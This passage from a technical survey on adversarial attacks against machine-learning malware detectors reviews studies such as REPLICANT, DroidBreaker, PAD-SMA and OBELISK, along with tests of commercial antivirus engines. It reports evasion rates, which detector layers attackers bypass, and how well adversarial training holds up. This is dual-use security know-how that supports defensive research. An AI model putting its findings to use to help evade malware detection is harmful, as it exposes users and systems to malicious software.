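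McFadden and colleagues then tried all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. REPLICANT's average evasion rate was 78.8%, with 7.4 queries per app. When the substitute differed from the target in design, feature list and training period, the rate was still 73.0%. Choosing fragments at random gave a rate of 59.4% over all combinations, so much of the evasion came from the fragments themselves, and the learned strategy added about 19 percentage points.

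Transfer attacks did much worse than attacks that could query the target. When REPLICANT prepared each app entirely on the substitute and then tried it once on the target, only 43.3% evaded detection. For DRMD, the rate was 4.2% in the combinations where everything differed between substitute and target, compared with 41.1% when REPLICANT could query the target.

#### How much malware the detectors caught before the attack

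The evasion rates cover only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught, and the detectors missed a lot of malware without any attack. Those trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year and 63.8% of malware from 2022. If 78.8% of the 2022 malware they caught could evade them, their detection rate would fall from about 36% to about 8%. Without any attack, their detection rate fell to 5% by 2024, about as large a drop as the attack would cause.

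These figures depend on what counts as malware. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. When they required four, the detectors missed a smaller share of malware from 2022 (46.9%), but REPLICANT's average evasion rate rose to 94.1%. They attribute the rise partly to clearer labels, which also improved the attacker's own substitute detector.

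McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each fragment changes the feature lists and calculated evasion from the changed vectors. They limited the attack to combinations of fragments that shouldn't conflict, but didn't report building or running the altered apps.

### How many altered apps still work

In *DroidBreaker* (June 2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues tested whether apps altered by several earlier attacks still worked. They first checked whether the apps could be built and installed, then ran a sample of them on a real phone for four minutes each and looked for crashes. Finally, they compared API calls, because an app can run without crashing and still have lost its harmful behaviour.

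| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Kept its API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same code after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same code after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, samples published by its developers | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
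| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The text of *DroidBreaker* gives 38 instead of 32 for the code with two repairs. The original code by Pierazzi and colleagues built four apps in the test against Drebin and none in the test against SecSVM. ADE built no apps from the collections that Scano and colleagues used, so they tested samples that ADE's developers had released.

Pierazzi and colleagues argued that their changes preserve behaviour by design, because the added code never executes. However, the attack also has to copy the code that each added fragment depends on. Some of the copied code was malformed, and Android would not run the apps that contained it.

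Despite these results, the original experiments may have produced some working apps. The attack dates from 2020 and is sensitive to the versions of several tools, and Scano and colleagues needed its developers' help to run it properly. Two modest repairs then got every tested app running. But earlier researchers often checked only that an app could be installed, or that it didn't crash when tapped at random. Neither check would have detected the 18 apps that ran without errors but didn't make all their original API calls.

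The copied code also changes the features the detector extracts. Pierazzi and colleagues planned to change an average of 5.0 features against Drebin and 13.3 against SecSVM, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively. The extra changes are the side-effect features they had described, but there were far more of them than they had planned for.

REPLICANT uses fragments from the same line of work. If its calculations leave out some of this extra code, real apps could score higher or lower than the calculated vectors. The 78.8% rate therefore best describes an attacker whose fragments all behave as expected.

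### Evasion rates with working apps

Scano and colleagues' attack, also called DroidBreaker, makes small changes to the parts of an app that detectors read. It can hide existing features as well as add new ones. In the black-box version, the attacker sees the detector's score and can query it up to 40 times per app.

For each test, Scano and colleagues chose 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. They compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, an earlier black-box attack. The table shows evasion rates before and after correcting for apps that no longer worked. The detector MaMaDroid models which kinds of API call tend to follow which.

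| Detector | Test apps | AdvDroidZero | DroidBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2018 | 84% → 48% | 94% → 86% |
| SecSVM | 2018 | 89% → 51% | 96% → 88% |
| APIGraph | 2018 | 70% → 40% | 95% → 87% |
| MaMaDroid | 2018 | 93% → 53% | 100% → 92% |
| Drebin | 2020–2022 | 31% → 18% | 96% → 88% |
| SecSVM | 2020–2022 | 33% → 19% | 95% → 87% |
| APIGraph | 2020–2022 | 30% → 17% | 85% → 78% |

The correction nearly halves AdvDroidZero's rates, so earlier studies that skipped such a check could have overstated their attacks' success by a similar amount. These detectors are still easy to evade, since DroidBreaker gets at least 78% of the malware past each of them even after the correction. On the apps from 2020 to 2022, Drebin caught 77.3% of unaltered malware. If 88% of the malware it caught can be altered to evade it and still work, Drebin would catch only about 9% of all the malware.

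The correction for AdvDroidZero may be too small. Only 66 of its 100 apps passed the installation test, yet 42 of the 50 apps in the running test had no errors. That result would be very unlikely if the 50 were a random sample of all 100, so they probably came from the 66 that installed. If so, the share of working apps is closer to 37% than 56%, and the 84% in the top row should fall to about 31% instead of 48%, unless the original rate already excluded the apps that failed to install.

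The behaviour check can wrongly fail an app that still works, because it requires every monitored function that the original app called to appear again in the altered app's log, with no allowance for ordinary variation between runs. Ling and colleagues measured that variation for Windows malware before setting their limit. Scano and colleagues reduced it by taking both versions of an app through its screens in the same systematic way, but a few apps may still have failed by chance. A four-minute run can also miss harmful behaviour that starts later.

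#### Fewer changes than expected

Scano and colleagues also tested white-box attacks on Drebin and SecSVM. DroidBreaker, a problem-space attack, got all the malware past both detectors while changing an average of only 1.0 feature for Drebin and 6.2 for SecSVM. A feature-space attack required just as many changes.

The difference between the detectors comes from their weights. Drebin can put a large weight on one feature, and changing that feature may be enough to evade detection. SecSVM limits every weight, so the attacker has to change several features to move the score as far, though six changes are still very few.

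DroidBreaker can disguise a network address or an API call in an app's code so that the detector no longer recognises it, although the app still uses it. Permissions are still hard to hide because Android itself has to read them in the manifest. MalSets and the non-negative networks protect only against attacks that add content, so they would not stop DroidBreaker from hiding addresses and API calls.

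Pierazzi and colleagues also required altered programs to look plausible to a person and to survive routine clean-up. Scano and colleagues dropped both conditions, arguing that fooling a detector and fooling an analyst are different goals, and that no learned malware detector cleans up the code first. That is reasonable for the detectors they tested, but the evasion rates might be lower against a product that does clean up the code.

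### Training a network on attacked samples

Adversarial training adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. In its standard form, it looks for the network settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ contains the permitted alterations of app $x$, $y$ is the app's correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the network's error. The inner step searches for the alteration that most increases this error, and the outer step adjusts the network to classify the altered app correctly. The two steps repeat many times. If the inner step uses a weak attack, the trained network withstands only weak attacks.

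Another defence adds a second model, $g$, which estimates the likelihood that someone has tampered with an app $x$. If $g(x)$ is below a threshold, the verdict of the main detector $f$ stands. If $g(x)$ is above the threshold and $f$ classifies the app as malicious, the system treats it as malware. If $g(x)$ is above the threshold but $f$ classifies the app as harmless, the system sets it aside for further analysis in deferred mode or treats it as malware in conservative mode.

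In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (May 2025), Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared eight neural networks for detecting Android malware. The baseline, DNN, has no defence. AT-rFGSM was trained on one type of attack, and AT-MaxMA on the strongest result from several attacks. KDE and DLA have an add-on that checks for unusual activity inside the main network, DNN+ has an extra output class for altered apps, and ICNN has a separate network that examines the app's features. PAD-SMA pairs the main network with an ICNN add-on and uses adversarial training on both.

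#### Why PAD-SMA seemed promising

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, designed PAD-SMA to make the inner step of adversarial training more reliable. An attacker who knows about the add-on has to fool both models, so the search tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'), 1\big) - \lambda\, g(x').$$

The first term is high when the main detector classifies the malware as harmless. The second subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, when the add-on rates the app as suspicious. An ordinary network's error has many peaks, so a search that always moves uphill can get stuck on a low one.

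Li and colleagues therefore chose an add-on whose output is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Subtracting this output from the error is like adding a dome. If the main detector is smooth and the dome curves strongly enough, the total has only one peak, so the search can find the strongest attack and the network can train on it.

This guarantee applies to the search during training. Unlike the certificates for smoothed detectors, it doesn't ensure that no alteration will change the verdict on a particular app. It also assumes continuous values, while the features are binary, so the search has to round its answer. An attacker can use a different $\lambda$ or rounding method.

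Li and colleagues tested PAD-SMA on Malscan, a collection of Android apps, and reported at least 83.45% accuracy under 27 attacks. This figure excludes a more effective attack that imitated ten or more harmless apps.

#### What the defences cost on ordinary apps

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used the same collection, with 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018 and the 10,000 most frequent Drebin features. They set each add-on's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary apps. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for deferred mode and the second for conservative mode.

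| Network | Malware missed | False positive rate | Apps set aside in deferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 2.13% | 3.13% | – |
| AT-rFGSM | 1.13% | 6.45% | – |
| AT-MaxMA | 0.77% | 9.61% | – |
| KDE | 2.24% / 2.13% | 3.17% / 5.53% | 3.71% |
| DLA | 1.53% / 1.39% | 2.61% / 4.28% | 5.54% |
| DNN+ | 1.54% / 1.45% | 2.23% / 6.22% | 4.98% |
| ICNN | 2.05% / 2.00% | 3.24% / 10.63% | 5.11% |
| PAD-SMA | 0.86% / 0.81% | 7.86% / 10.43% | 4.56% |

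Adversarial training made the networks flag more apps, both malicious and harmless, so they missed less malware but raised two to three times as many false alarms as the undefended network. If 10% of apps were malicious, almost half of the apps that PAD-SMA flagged in conservative mode would be harmless. In deferred mode, it would also set aside about 46,000 of every million apps for a person to examine.

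The low rates of missed malware reflect an easy test. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi split the apps at random, so the training and test apps came from the same years. McFadden and colleagues tested on malware from the year after training, and their detectors missed nearly two thirds of it.

### A stronger test of the defended networks

Gradient-based attacks usually produce fractional feature values, such as 0.3 for a permission, and then round them to 0 or 1, which can make an otherwise successful attack fail. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed σ-binary, an attack that accounts for the 0-or-1 limit throughout and changes as few features as possible. It is a white-box attack in which the attacker knows about the add-on.

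They ran it on 3,104 malicious samples. The table shows the share of these samples that each network still detected, by the number of features the attacker could change. For networks with an add-on, the figures are for conservative mode.

| Network | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AT-rFGSM | 48.7% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| AT-MaxMA | 76.7% | 34.8% | 3.4% |
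| KDE | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DLA | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DNN+ | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ICNN | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PAD-SMA | 63.7% | 10.2% | 5.4% |

In this test, PAD-SMA's detection rate fell from about 99% to 5.4%. The claim that it keeps at least 83.45% accuracy did not hold, even on the same dataset.

The new attack explains only part of the difference. The best version of projected gradient descent, a standard method that Li and colleagues also describe, got 79.9% of the samples past PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave every gradient-based attack 10,000 steps and tuned its settings to each defence, and they criticise earlier evaluations for using few steps and the same settings throughout. Their rounding method also raised one older attack's success rate against PAD-SMA to 36.82%, from 8.25% with the better of the two usual methods.

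#### Which defences helped

Adversarial training made evasion harder. A successful attack typically needed 4 changes against the undefended network, 13 against PAD-SMA and 30 against AT-MaxMA. Higher false positive rates could explain part of this increase. But ICNN flagged as many harmless apps as PAD-SMA in conservative mode and still failed after a few changes, so false alarms alone can't explain the improvement.

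Add-ons without adversarial training gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about them, and not much more against one who didn't. When the attack ignored the add-on, 91.8% of samples still got past KDE, 94.2% past DLA and 97.9% past ICNN. DNN+ did best of the four, but 61.4% of samples still got past it.

Only 3.3% of samples evaded PAD-SMA in that easier test. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi list its evasion rate in deferred mode as 100% because that rate leaves out every sample the add-on sets aside. The add-on set aside 96.7% of the samples, and the remaining 3.3% all evaded the main detector. Whether deferral counts as a success depends on what happens to the apps set aside.

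PAD-SMA's advantage over AT-MaxMA, a simpler form of adversarial training, is less clear. AT-MaxMA detected more malware when the attacker could change up to 10 or up to 50 features, and it had a slightly lower false positive rate and used less computation. PAD-SMA detected more only when the attacker could change any number of features, and then by two percentage points.

All of these are feature-space results. DroidBreaker's white-box test suggests that, for simple detectors, results on altered vectors can be close to results on working apps, but Scano and colleagues didn't test the networks in this comparison. The attacks that defeated PAD-SMA needed more changes than those on Drebin and SecSVM, and each extra change raises the risk of breaking the app.

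### REPLICANT's samples as training data

McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT for adversarial training, on the Drebin features. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new white-box version of the attack against the detector, added every sample that evaded the detector to its training data, and retrained it. They did the same with APG for comparison. The table shows average evasion rates across the seven detectors after the last round.

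| Samples used in training | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's samples protected the detectors against both attacks, but unevenly. APG still got 51.2% of malware past HCC after that training. Training on APG's samples left the detectors vulnerable to REPLICANT, probably because APG is deterministic and tends to choose the same few fragments, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns.

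Adversarial training lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month after training from 80.4% to 74.8%. SecSVM had the largest drop, from 78.7% to 60.8%. Over three years, the average F1 score was slightly higher with adversarial training than without it (29.5% against 26.7%), perhaps because the altered samples resembled some later malware.

In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the available fragments. REPLICANT's evasion rate was 8.7% when it was limited to the same half, but 91.3% when it could use all of them. The detectors had learned to resist only the fragments used in training, so an attacker could evade them with new ones.

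Updating the hardened detectors as malware changed also made them easier to evade. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised their three-year F1 score from 29.5% to 47.9%, but REPLICANT's evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When McFadden and colleagues also added new altered samples every month, the F1 score was 49.0% and the evasion rate was 0.6%.

The 0.6% is probably too optimistic, because the attacker in this experiment kept the strategy it had learned at the start. A fixed attacker like this evaded hardened detectors that received no monthly updates 0.1% of the time, compared with the 9.9% in the table for an attacker that could learn from the hardened detector.

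## OBELISK: signatures, file features and behaviour in one system

Adversarial training made Android detectors harder to evade, but it caused more false alarms and protected mainly against the attacks used in training. Antivirus companies describe another kind of protection, in which a file passes through several detectors in turn. The companies publish little about how their products work, so in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte and colleagues built an imitation called OBELISK and tested how well the whole system withstands attack.

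### Three layers, from fastest to slowest

The first layer checks a file against 236 signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures from public sources and discarded any that flagged even one harmless training file. They had to be strict because false alarms from signatures can't be reduced later by tuning. An earlier system, *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024), used about 2,700 signatures without this selection, and the signatures alone flagged 0.9% of harmless files in one test collection. The first layer also holds the fingerprints of 2,648 Windows system files and immediately passes any file that matches one as harmless.

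The second layer applies boosted trees to EMBER features and estimates the probability that the file is malicious.

The third layer analyses a program's behaviour. An emulator called Speakeasy imitates Windows, runs the program and records its actions in a report. Nebula, a transformer, processes the report (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, *Nebula*, 2023). It uses several kinds of behaviour together: API calls with their arguments and results, file operations, network connections, and access to the registry, where Windows stores settings. Nebula discards the rest of the report and replaces values that vary from run to run, such as file hashes, with general labels.

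Without this cleaning, Nebula's F1 score was 98.8% on files from the training period but 75.0% on files collected three months later. With it, the score on the later files was 91.4%.

Nebula reads the first 512 tokens of the cleaned report. It compares tokens only within blocks of 64, which cuts the number of comparisons from $512^2 = 262{,}144$ to $8 \times 64^2 = 32{,}768$. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 52–57% of malware, depending on how it split the text into tokens, while the next best behaviour-based model caught 43%. Trizna and colleagues didn't test Nebula under attack.

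The emulator is a weak point because it doesn't support every Windows function and stops when a program calls an unsupported one. According to *A Lean Transformer Model for Dynamic Malware Analysis and Detection* (2024), 18% of the reports in the collection that OBELISK uses have at most 50 tokens, which gives the detector little data to analyse. Emulation failed completely for about 22% of OBELISK's training files.

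Ponte and colleagues tested OBELISK only on files that the emulator could process, but a commercial product has to give a verdict on the others too. SLIFER also had to classify files it couldn't process. When it treated them as harmless, it caught 89% of malware in the larger of its two collections and flagged 6.4% of harmless files. Treating them as malicious raised those figures to 96% and 26%.

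### How a sequence differs from fusion

A fused detector combines its evidence before it decides, so a harmless-looking modality can outweigh a suspicious one. In the standard version of OBELISK, each layer can flag a file by itself. Let $s = 1$ if a signature matches, let $p$ be the probability from the boosted trees and $q$ the score from Nebula, and let $t$ and $u$ be the thresholds for the two models. The standard system flags a file (other than a known Windows file) when

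$$s = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge t \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge u.$$

An attacker therefore has to get past all three layers, and a very low $p$ can't cancel out a high $q$. The disadvantage is that detection is slow, because the system has to emulate nearly every harmless program before clearing it. The standard system needs at least four seconds per file on average.

The faster versions use two thresholds for the boosted trees, both set by a small number $\delta$. If $p \le \delta$, the system passes the file as harmless. If $p \ge 1 - \delta$, it flags the file. Only files in between go to Nebula, so the rule becomes

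$$s = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\delta < p < 1-\delta \;\text{ and }\; q \ge u\big).$$

An attacker can therefore avoid Nebula by lowering a malicious file's $p$ far enough. Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of $\delta$, from 0.0001 to 0.037. If an attack lowers $p$ to 0.02, the system immediately accepts the file as benign when $\delta = 0.037$, but sends it to Nebula when $\delta = 0.003$.

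The layers can also filter the training data. If a signature already matches a file, the boosted trees may not need to train on it, and Nebula could train only on files that the trees classify with low confidence. Ponte and colleagues tested three faster versions of the system at each of the 12 values of $\delta$ and compared these 36 systems with the standard one.

| Version | Thresholds for the trees | Files used to train the trees | Reports used to train Nebula |
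|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | one | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | two | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | two | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | two | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on $\delta$ |

Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file, so producing 67,611 reports takes roughly 150 hours, while 3,373 reports take less than eight hours. OBV3 with the largest $\delta$ is the fastest system to train and among the fastest to run. It still caught about 96% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

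Sending fewer files to Nebula improved detection of unaltered malware because Nebula is less accurate than the trees. Without an attacker, the shortcut therefore seems to improve both speed and accuracy.

### Four attackers with different knowledge

Ponte and colleagues defined four threat models that differ in what the attacker knows about the system. In all four, the attacker adds content to a malicious file without changing its code, either as new sections copied from harmless programs or as 0.5 to 1.5 KB of padding at the end of the file. They used 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers.

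| Threat model | What the attacker knows | What the attack is optimised against |
|---|---|---|
| TM1 | no internal details | a public boosted-tree model |
| TM2 | the signatures | the signatures and the public model |
| TM3 | the boosted trees | OBELISK's own trees |
| TM4 | the signatures and the trees | the signatures and OBELISK's own trees |

An attacker could plausibly know the first two layers because antivirus products often store signatures and file-feature models on the customer's computer, where the attacker can study them. The behavioural layer may run on the antivirus company's servers instead.

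Even in TM4, the attacker doesn't know $\delta$. Ponte and colleagues had the attacker assume a threshold that would give 1% false positives on other data. An attack can therefore stop when the file's probability is below the assumed threshold but still too high for the shortcut. An attacker who knew $\delta$ would know better how far to lower the probability.

### Worst-case detection

Each threat model includes several attacks, and a file that resists one may not resist another. Ponte and colleagues therefore report a worst-case detection rate, which counts a malicious file as detected only if the system catches every altered version of it. For a detector $f$, a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ malicious files $x_i$, the rate is

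$$DR_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = 1\big].$$

If three attacks each get a different 20% of the files past the detector, the detection rate is 80% under each attack but 40% in the worst case. If all three get the same 20% past it, the worst-case rate is also 80%.

Ponte and colleagues set all 37 systems to a false positive rate of about 1% before the attacks. They plot the worst-case rates on charts without listing the values, but their text ranks the systems:

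| Version | Worst-case detection compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Standard | highest in almost every threat model, tied for highest in TM3 |
| OBV1 and OBV2 | next, and best at intermediate values of $\delta$ (about 0.003 to 0.005) |
| OBV3, $\delta \approx 0.003$ | best of the OBV3 systems, on average less than 10% below the standard system |
| OBV3, other values of $\delta$ | lowest as a group |

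The $\delta$ that worked best on unaltered files was therefore not the best under attack. A large $\delta$ makes the shortcut easier to reach, but a very small one probably makes the system rely too much on Nebula, the less accurate model. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the trees flag a file only if they are at least 99.99% certain, so a slight drop in their score leaves the verdict to Nebula.

The transfer rate, the share of attacks that fooled both the model they were optimised against and the complete system, rose from TM1 to TM4. It measures how useful the attacker's knowledge is, but it isn't the share of all malware that evaded the system.

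The worst-case rates for different threat models aren't strictly comparable either. TM1 and TM2 have three sets of altered files each, while TM3 and TM4 have six, because Ponte and colleagues attacked two versions of the trees. If the worst case draws on all six, the better-informed attacker also gets more attempts.

### What each layer stopped

On unaltered files, the signatures correctly classified about 13% of the test set with almost no false alarms. In the versions with two thresholds, the boosted trees decided about 80% of files. In the standard system, Nebula produced about 47% of all correct verdicts, mostly on harmless programs that the earlier layers could not clear.

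Signatures became much more important under attack. In the standard system, they stopped about 75% of the attacks in TM1 and TM3, where the attacker didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% in TM2 and TM4.

The lower figure is probably close to what the signatures catch without any attack. If all the files in that 13% were malware, they would make up about 28% of the malware in the test set. The attacker in TM2 and TM4 therefore only had to avoid adding new patterns that the signatures recognised, and could leave the existing ones in place.

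The SLIFER experiments had already shown that added content can trigger a signature. One rule fired because the altered file contained several manifests, where a normal program has one. Another fired because content taken from a harmless program contained traces of a scripting language that malware often uses. In one case, the supposedly harmless source seems to have been malware. Added content also disabled some rules by making files larger than the rules' size limits.

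The 75% figure is hard to interpret exactly because Ponte and colleagues don't explain which layer they credit when different layers stop different versions of a file. TM1 and TM3 also include files with sections copied from Windows, and those sections never triggered a signature. If the original malware matched no rule, another layer must have stopped the version with the copied sections.

Nebula helped against attacks only when it was trained on the full set of reports. In OBV3 with the largest $\delta$, it stopped almost none of the files that got past the first two layers. The small training set is one likely reason, but the choice of files may also matter. This copy of Nebula was trained only on files that the trees could not classify with confidence. That set contained few examples of ordinary malware that the trees would normally flag with confidence, but an attack can cause such malware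 to reach Nebula.

In the same system, an attacker could often avoid Nebula by evading the trees. The fastest version, which caught 96% of unaltered malware, therefore depended mostly on its first two layers.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, found that a file-feature model became more robust when it trained on a smaller set containing only files that signatures had missed. The signatures' false alarms set a lower limit on the system's false positive rate, which OBELISK's stricter selection was meant to avoid. Training on less data did not make OBELISK more robust, so the earlier result may depend on the signatures or the training collection.

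#### The earlier system in numbers

SLIFER allows a more exact comparison of the layers. It checked each file with signatures, then MalConv, boosted trees and Nebula, and labelled a file harmless only if none of them flagged it. The attacker knew that the system contained the public boosted-tree model and optimised the files to evade only that model.

The attack started with 1,000 malicious files that the trees had caught. Adding sections got 388 of them past the trees, and padding got 469 past. The full system had caught all of these files before they were altered. The table gives detection rates on the altered files.

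| Version of SLIFER | Added sections | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 86% | 87% |
| Without Nebula | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |
| Nebula alone | 45% | 44% |

Both layers helped, and signatures helped more. The 86% detection rate applies only to files that had already evaded the trees. The trees still caught the other 612 files, so the full system would have caught about 946 of the original 1,000. The emulator couldn't process half of the files that the system missed.

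Nebula alone had caught 47% and 45% of the same files before the attacks, so its detection rate hardly changed. Its main weakness was that it missed more than half of the unaltered malware. Some files' scores still changed after the attack, although the added content never executes. Speakeasy can report a different file name or time on each run, which changes the text that Nebula reads.

### Attacks also slow the system down

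The attacks made OBELISK slower even when they failed to evade it. Added content makes a file larger, so extracting its features takes longer. Files that get past the first two layers are delayed more, because they must also go through emulation. Feature extraction takes about 0.26 seconds and emulation takes 8.1 seconds, so malware that the trees would have stopped now takes roughly 30 times as long to classify.

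The two-threshold versions are faster when the trees decide most files with confidence, so an attack that makes the trees uncertain removes that advantage. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether someone could deliberately overload the behavioural layer this way. The delay could also matter for a single file if the program is already running on a customer's computer while a remote server analyses it.

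### An upper limit on robustness

No attack in the test was optimised against the complete system. Doing so would require a verdict from every layer, including emulation, after each change to a file. These attacks used up to 500 queries per file, so emulation alone could take more than an hour for each one. One attack on one system could take about a month for 700 files processed one after another.

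The attacks targeted the early layers rather than the final verdict. Ponte and colleagues then tested the altered files on the full system. An attacker who could use the final verdict would do at least as well, so the measured detection rates are an upper bound on OBELISK's robustness. The worst-case calculation makes the test stricter, but only for the attacks in the set.

None of the attacks tried to disguise behaviour. Ponte and colleagues explain that existing tools for this have no public code, depend on sandbox software that is no longer maintained, or change only recorded features. They also didn't measure the effect of packing or obfuscation separately. The malware dates from 2022, so the results don't show how well OBELISK would detect current malware, with or without an attack.

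### Attacks that change behaviour

Adding unused sections leaves a program's behaviour intact, but an attacker can also make the program run extra API calls that don't interfere with its work. *Tarallo* describes such an attack on a detector that uses a recurrent neural network to read API calls in order. The white-box version of the attack uses the network's gradient to choose which calls to add and where.

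In feature space, the attack got 97.4% of the recorded sequences past the detector while adding at most 20% more calls. Under the same limit, an earlier attack reached 64.9% and adding random calls reached 26.7%. Without the limit, the new attack needed an average of 27 extra calls, compared with 202 for the earlier one.

Working malware is harder to disguise than a single recorded run because it may behave differently each time, so extra calls that hide one run may not hide the next. The Tarallo team therefore optimised the extra calls against several recorded runs together, then modified the programs and ran them again. With at most 20% more calls, 837 of 1,120 runs (74.7%) evaded the detector.

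The paper also reports a success rate of up to 99% for working malware, but this figure comes from a subgroup of only 73 runs, 72 of which succeeded. The subgroup was defined by the number of API calls available to the attack. In a separate check, 89% of the modified programs kept their original behaviour. The true share may be higher, since some of the differences in behaviour could be normal variation between runs.

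The attack shows that behaviour isn't inherently harder to disguise than file content. It targeted a different model, so it doesn't give an evasion rate for OBELISK. To evade OBELISK, the modified file would also have to get past the signatures and the boosted trees, which might detect the added section and the redirected calls in the program's code.

Some defences try to ignore behaviour that attackers add. The system in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looks for short groups of actions that serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file. If an attacker inserts unrelated calls between these actions, the system can still find the group by searching for its actions in order. It discards calls that belong to no known group, then uses transformers to analyse each group and the relations between groups.

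Zhan and colleagues report that this defence worked better against attacks than the methods they compared it with. They assume the attacker has only limited knowledge, gained by querying the detector. An attacker who knew the groups could add complete harmless ones, which the system would keep. The defence would then depend on how well the system classifies the whole sequence.

### Behaviour-based detectors on real computers

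Behaviour-based detectors can lose most of their detection rate without any attack. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three such detectors on about a million recordings of 26,000 programs running on users' computers. An antivirus company made the recordings when its earlier layers could not classify a program as harmful or harmless. The table gives approximate detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

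| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox recordings | Sandbox recordings of a standard collection | 95% |
| Sandbox recordings | Sandbox recordings, weighted towards files that earlier layers leave undecided | 60% |
| Sandbox recordings | Recordings from users' computers | 17% |
| Recordings from users' computers | Recordings from users' computers | 49% |

Detection falls from 95% to 60% because earlier layers remove the easy cases, leaving mostly difficult ones for the behaviour-based detector at the end. A high detection rate on a standard collection is therefore weak evidence of how much such a detector would add to a layered product.

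The further fall to 17% comes from differences between sandboxes and real computers. Some malware recognises a sandbox and stops early, so the detectors learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware. That clue doesn't work on users' computers. Related programs also behave almost identically in a sandbox, while the same program can behave quite differently from one user's computer to another.

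Kaya and colleagues trained the detectors to classify different recordings of the same program consistently, and adjusted the training data or labels to reflect the harder cases. These changes raised the detection rate from 17% to 22% for detectors trained on sandbox recordings and from 49% to 52% for those trained on recordings from users' computers. Training on recordings from users' computers helped far more than changing the training method, but mainly antivirus companies can collect those recordings at scale.

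## Commercial antivirus engines

Researchers can test real antivirus engines, rather than an imitation like OBELISK, by scanning malicious files before and after altering them. Many use VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through about 70 antivirus engines and lists their verdicts. In most of these tests, the leading commercial engines miss far fewer altered files than research models do. But results vary widely between engines, and a scan doesn't show whether an altered file evaded a learned model or only stopped matching a signature.

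### The May 2026 dataset

Košťál and Jureček published their two collections of altered malware in May 2026. The EMBER classifier had detected 25,204 of the original files in the collection sorted by malware type, such as trojans or spyware. After alteration, 23,239 of them (92.2%) evaded it.

The commercial engines on VirusTotal did much better overall, but their results varied. Košťál and Jureček looked separately at ten products that AV-TEST, a testing institute, had given top ratings in February 2026. Most resisted the attacks well, but a few were noticeably weaker. Some of the other engines missed altered files fairly consistently. The drops in detection appear only in charts with the vendors' names removed, so they can't be matched to particular products.

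How the files were chosen affects these results. For each file, Košťál and Jureček generally kept the altered version with the lowest EMBER score, but success against EMBER did not carry over well to the leading products. Tools that targeted models other than EMBER generally did better against commercial engines.

The ten leading products lost less detection on the collection sorted by type than on the one sorted by family. Košťál and Jureček think this is a side effect of the selection, since some tools used alone had lowered certain engines' detection considerably. But selection can't explain all of it, because most individual tools also did worse against the leading products on the collection sorted by type. An attacker who kept the version that worked best against one particular engine would probably evade that engine more often than the published files do.

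#### Differences between malware families

The charts separate the engines' results by attack tool and by vendor, but not by malware family or type. Data on unaltered Android malware suggest that detection depends heavily on family. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset built from analysts' reports, more than 42 engines flagged even the hardest-to-detect samples of the Cookiethief family, while no engine flagged some samples of Gigabud. An average over all families hides such differences. It can also obscure an attack's effect, because altering a Gigabud sample may not lower its detection count if no engine flagged the original.

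*LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite parts of existing malware and found modest drops in detection that varied between programs. Detection of the Babuk ransomware on VirusTotal fell from 71.8% to 64.9% at its lowest. For the Conti ransomware, the average fell from 79.3% to 71.6%, while most versions of a password stealer called Prosto stayed close to the original 72.3%. Each result covers a single program, so they are weak evidence about whole malware families.

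### Earlier tests on VirusTotal

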